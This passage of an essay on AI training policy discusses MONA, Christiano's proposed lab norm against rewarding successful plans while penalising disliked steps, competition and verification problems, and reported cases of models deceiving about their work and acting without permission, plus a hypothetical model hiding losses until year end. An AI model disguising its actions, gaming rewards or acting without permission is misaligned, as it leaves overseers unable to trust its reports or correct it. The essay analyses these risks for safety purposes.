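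Developers could also undo MONA's protection by accident. If an overseer's approval turned out to be mistaken, the developer might train a new overseer on how last year's plans ended. The new overseer would forecast better, but if some of those plans succeeded through hidden cheating, it would also learn to approve of similar steps. Repeating this each year would bring back some of the pressure towards long-run results that MONA was meant to remove.

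### Whether laboratories could agree on a limit

In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano suggested that AI laboratories could make themselves considerably safer by agreeing to avoid training in which the developer penalises the steps people dislike in a model's plans but keeps rewarding plans that succeed. A model trained this way is likely to learn to disguise what it is doing. Christiano hoped the laboratories would come to regard this combination of penalties and rewards as unacceptable.

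His norm would still allow some training on final results. He thought that if a model already worked in small, humanlike steps, a little training on whether it reached the goal would mostly make it better at those steps. He was more worried about long end-to-end training, which could produce unfamiliar and more frightening behaviour, though he thought it might be extremely expensive. He wanted researchers to develop alternatives so that nobody would need it.

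OpenAI's guidelines follow this advice only in part. They recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. But they also recommend penalising models that try to exploit their training environments, which is close to the combination Christiano warned about. The guidelines also recommend fixing the weaknesses in the environments, which is safer by Christiano's argument because cheating then no longer earns reward, whether or not anyone notices it.

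Competition would make a broader agreement harder to keep. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months nearly all the improvement came from post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. A company that gave up reinforcement learning altogether would soon fall behind.

Developers would lose much less at the moment by giving up only real-world outcome training, since the leading models whose training is public were trained without it. That makes this a good time to agree on a limit, before any company depends on this kind of training. If Patel and Reed are right that models can learn to run businesses only from real results, developers will lose more by keeping the agreement as other kinds of training run out of easy gains.

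A rival would also need a way to check that others were complying. People outside a company usually can't see where its rewards come from, although assessors with access to training data could. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body would be an obvious one to write such a rule, but its founders would gain the most from a weak one.

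There is more support for slowing down than there was a year ago. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a framework for slowing AI development, which Altman and Elon Musk backed. It also reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continuing quickly, and that President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. OpenAI said that month that it didn't believe the industry could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate the pace across laboratories and countries, according to Fortune. Such coordination would be difficult while the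 American government rejects the reason for it.

A successful slowdown might not prevent real-world outcome training, because these proposals address only the speed of development. Slower development could even make results that take a year to arrive more useful, because models would change less in the meantime.

The companies did accept some burdens without waiting for their rivals. According to InfoCom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worthwhile for a company acting alone, because he thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI found a less burdensome arrangement, using its stored copy of the web, and adopted it without a binding agreement. This gives some support to Edelman's view that companies will act against misbehaviour when it is visible and hurts them. The damage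 was at first to an outsider, Hugging Face, but it then led to delays, bad publicity and a lawsuit for OpenAI.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. This again fits Edelman's view. But OpenAI hopes to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning, the remedy Christiano expected companies to use. The company would need good tests to tell whether the extra training had really made the model more honest.

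Commercial self-interest protects less reliably against the harm that training on yearly profits might cause. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that people discovered within days, while the models involved were still in training or testing. If a model learned to keep problems out of the accounts until the end of the year, its developer would get no such warning and would meanwhile see the model as a good investment.
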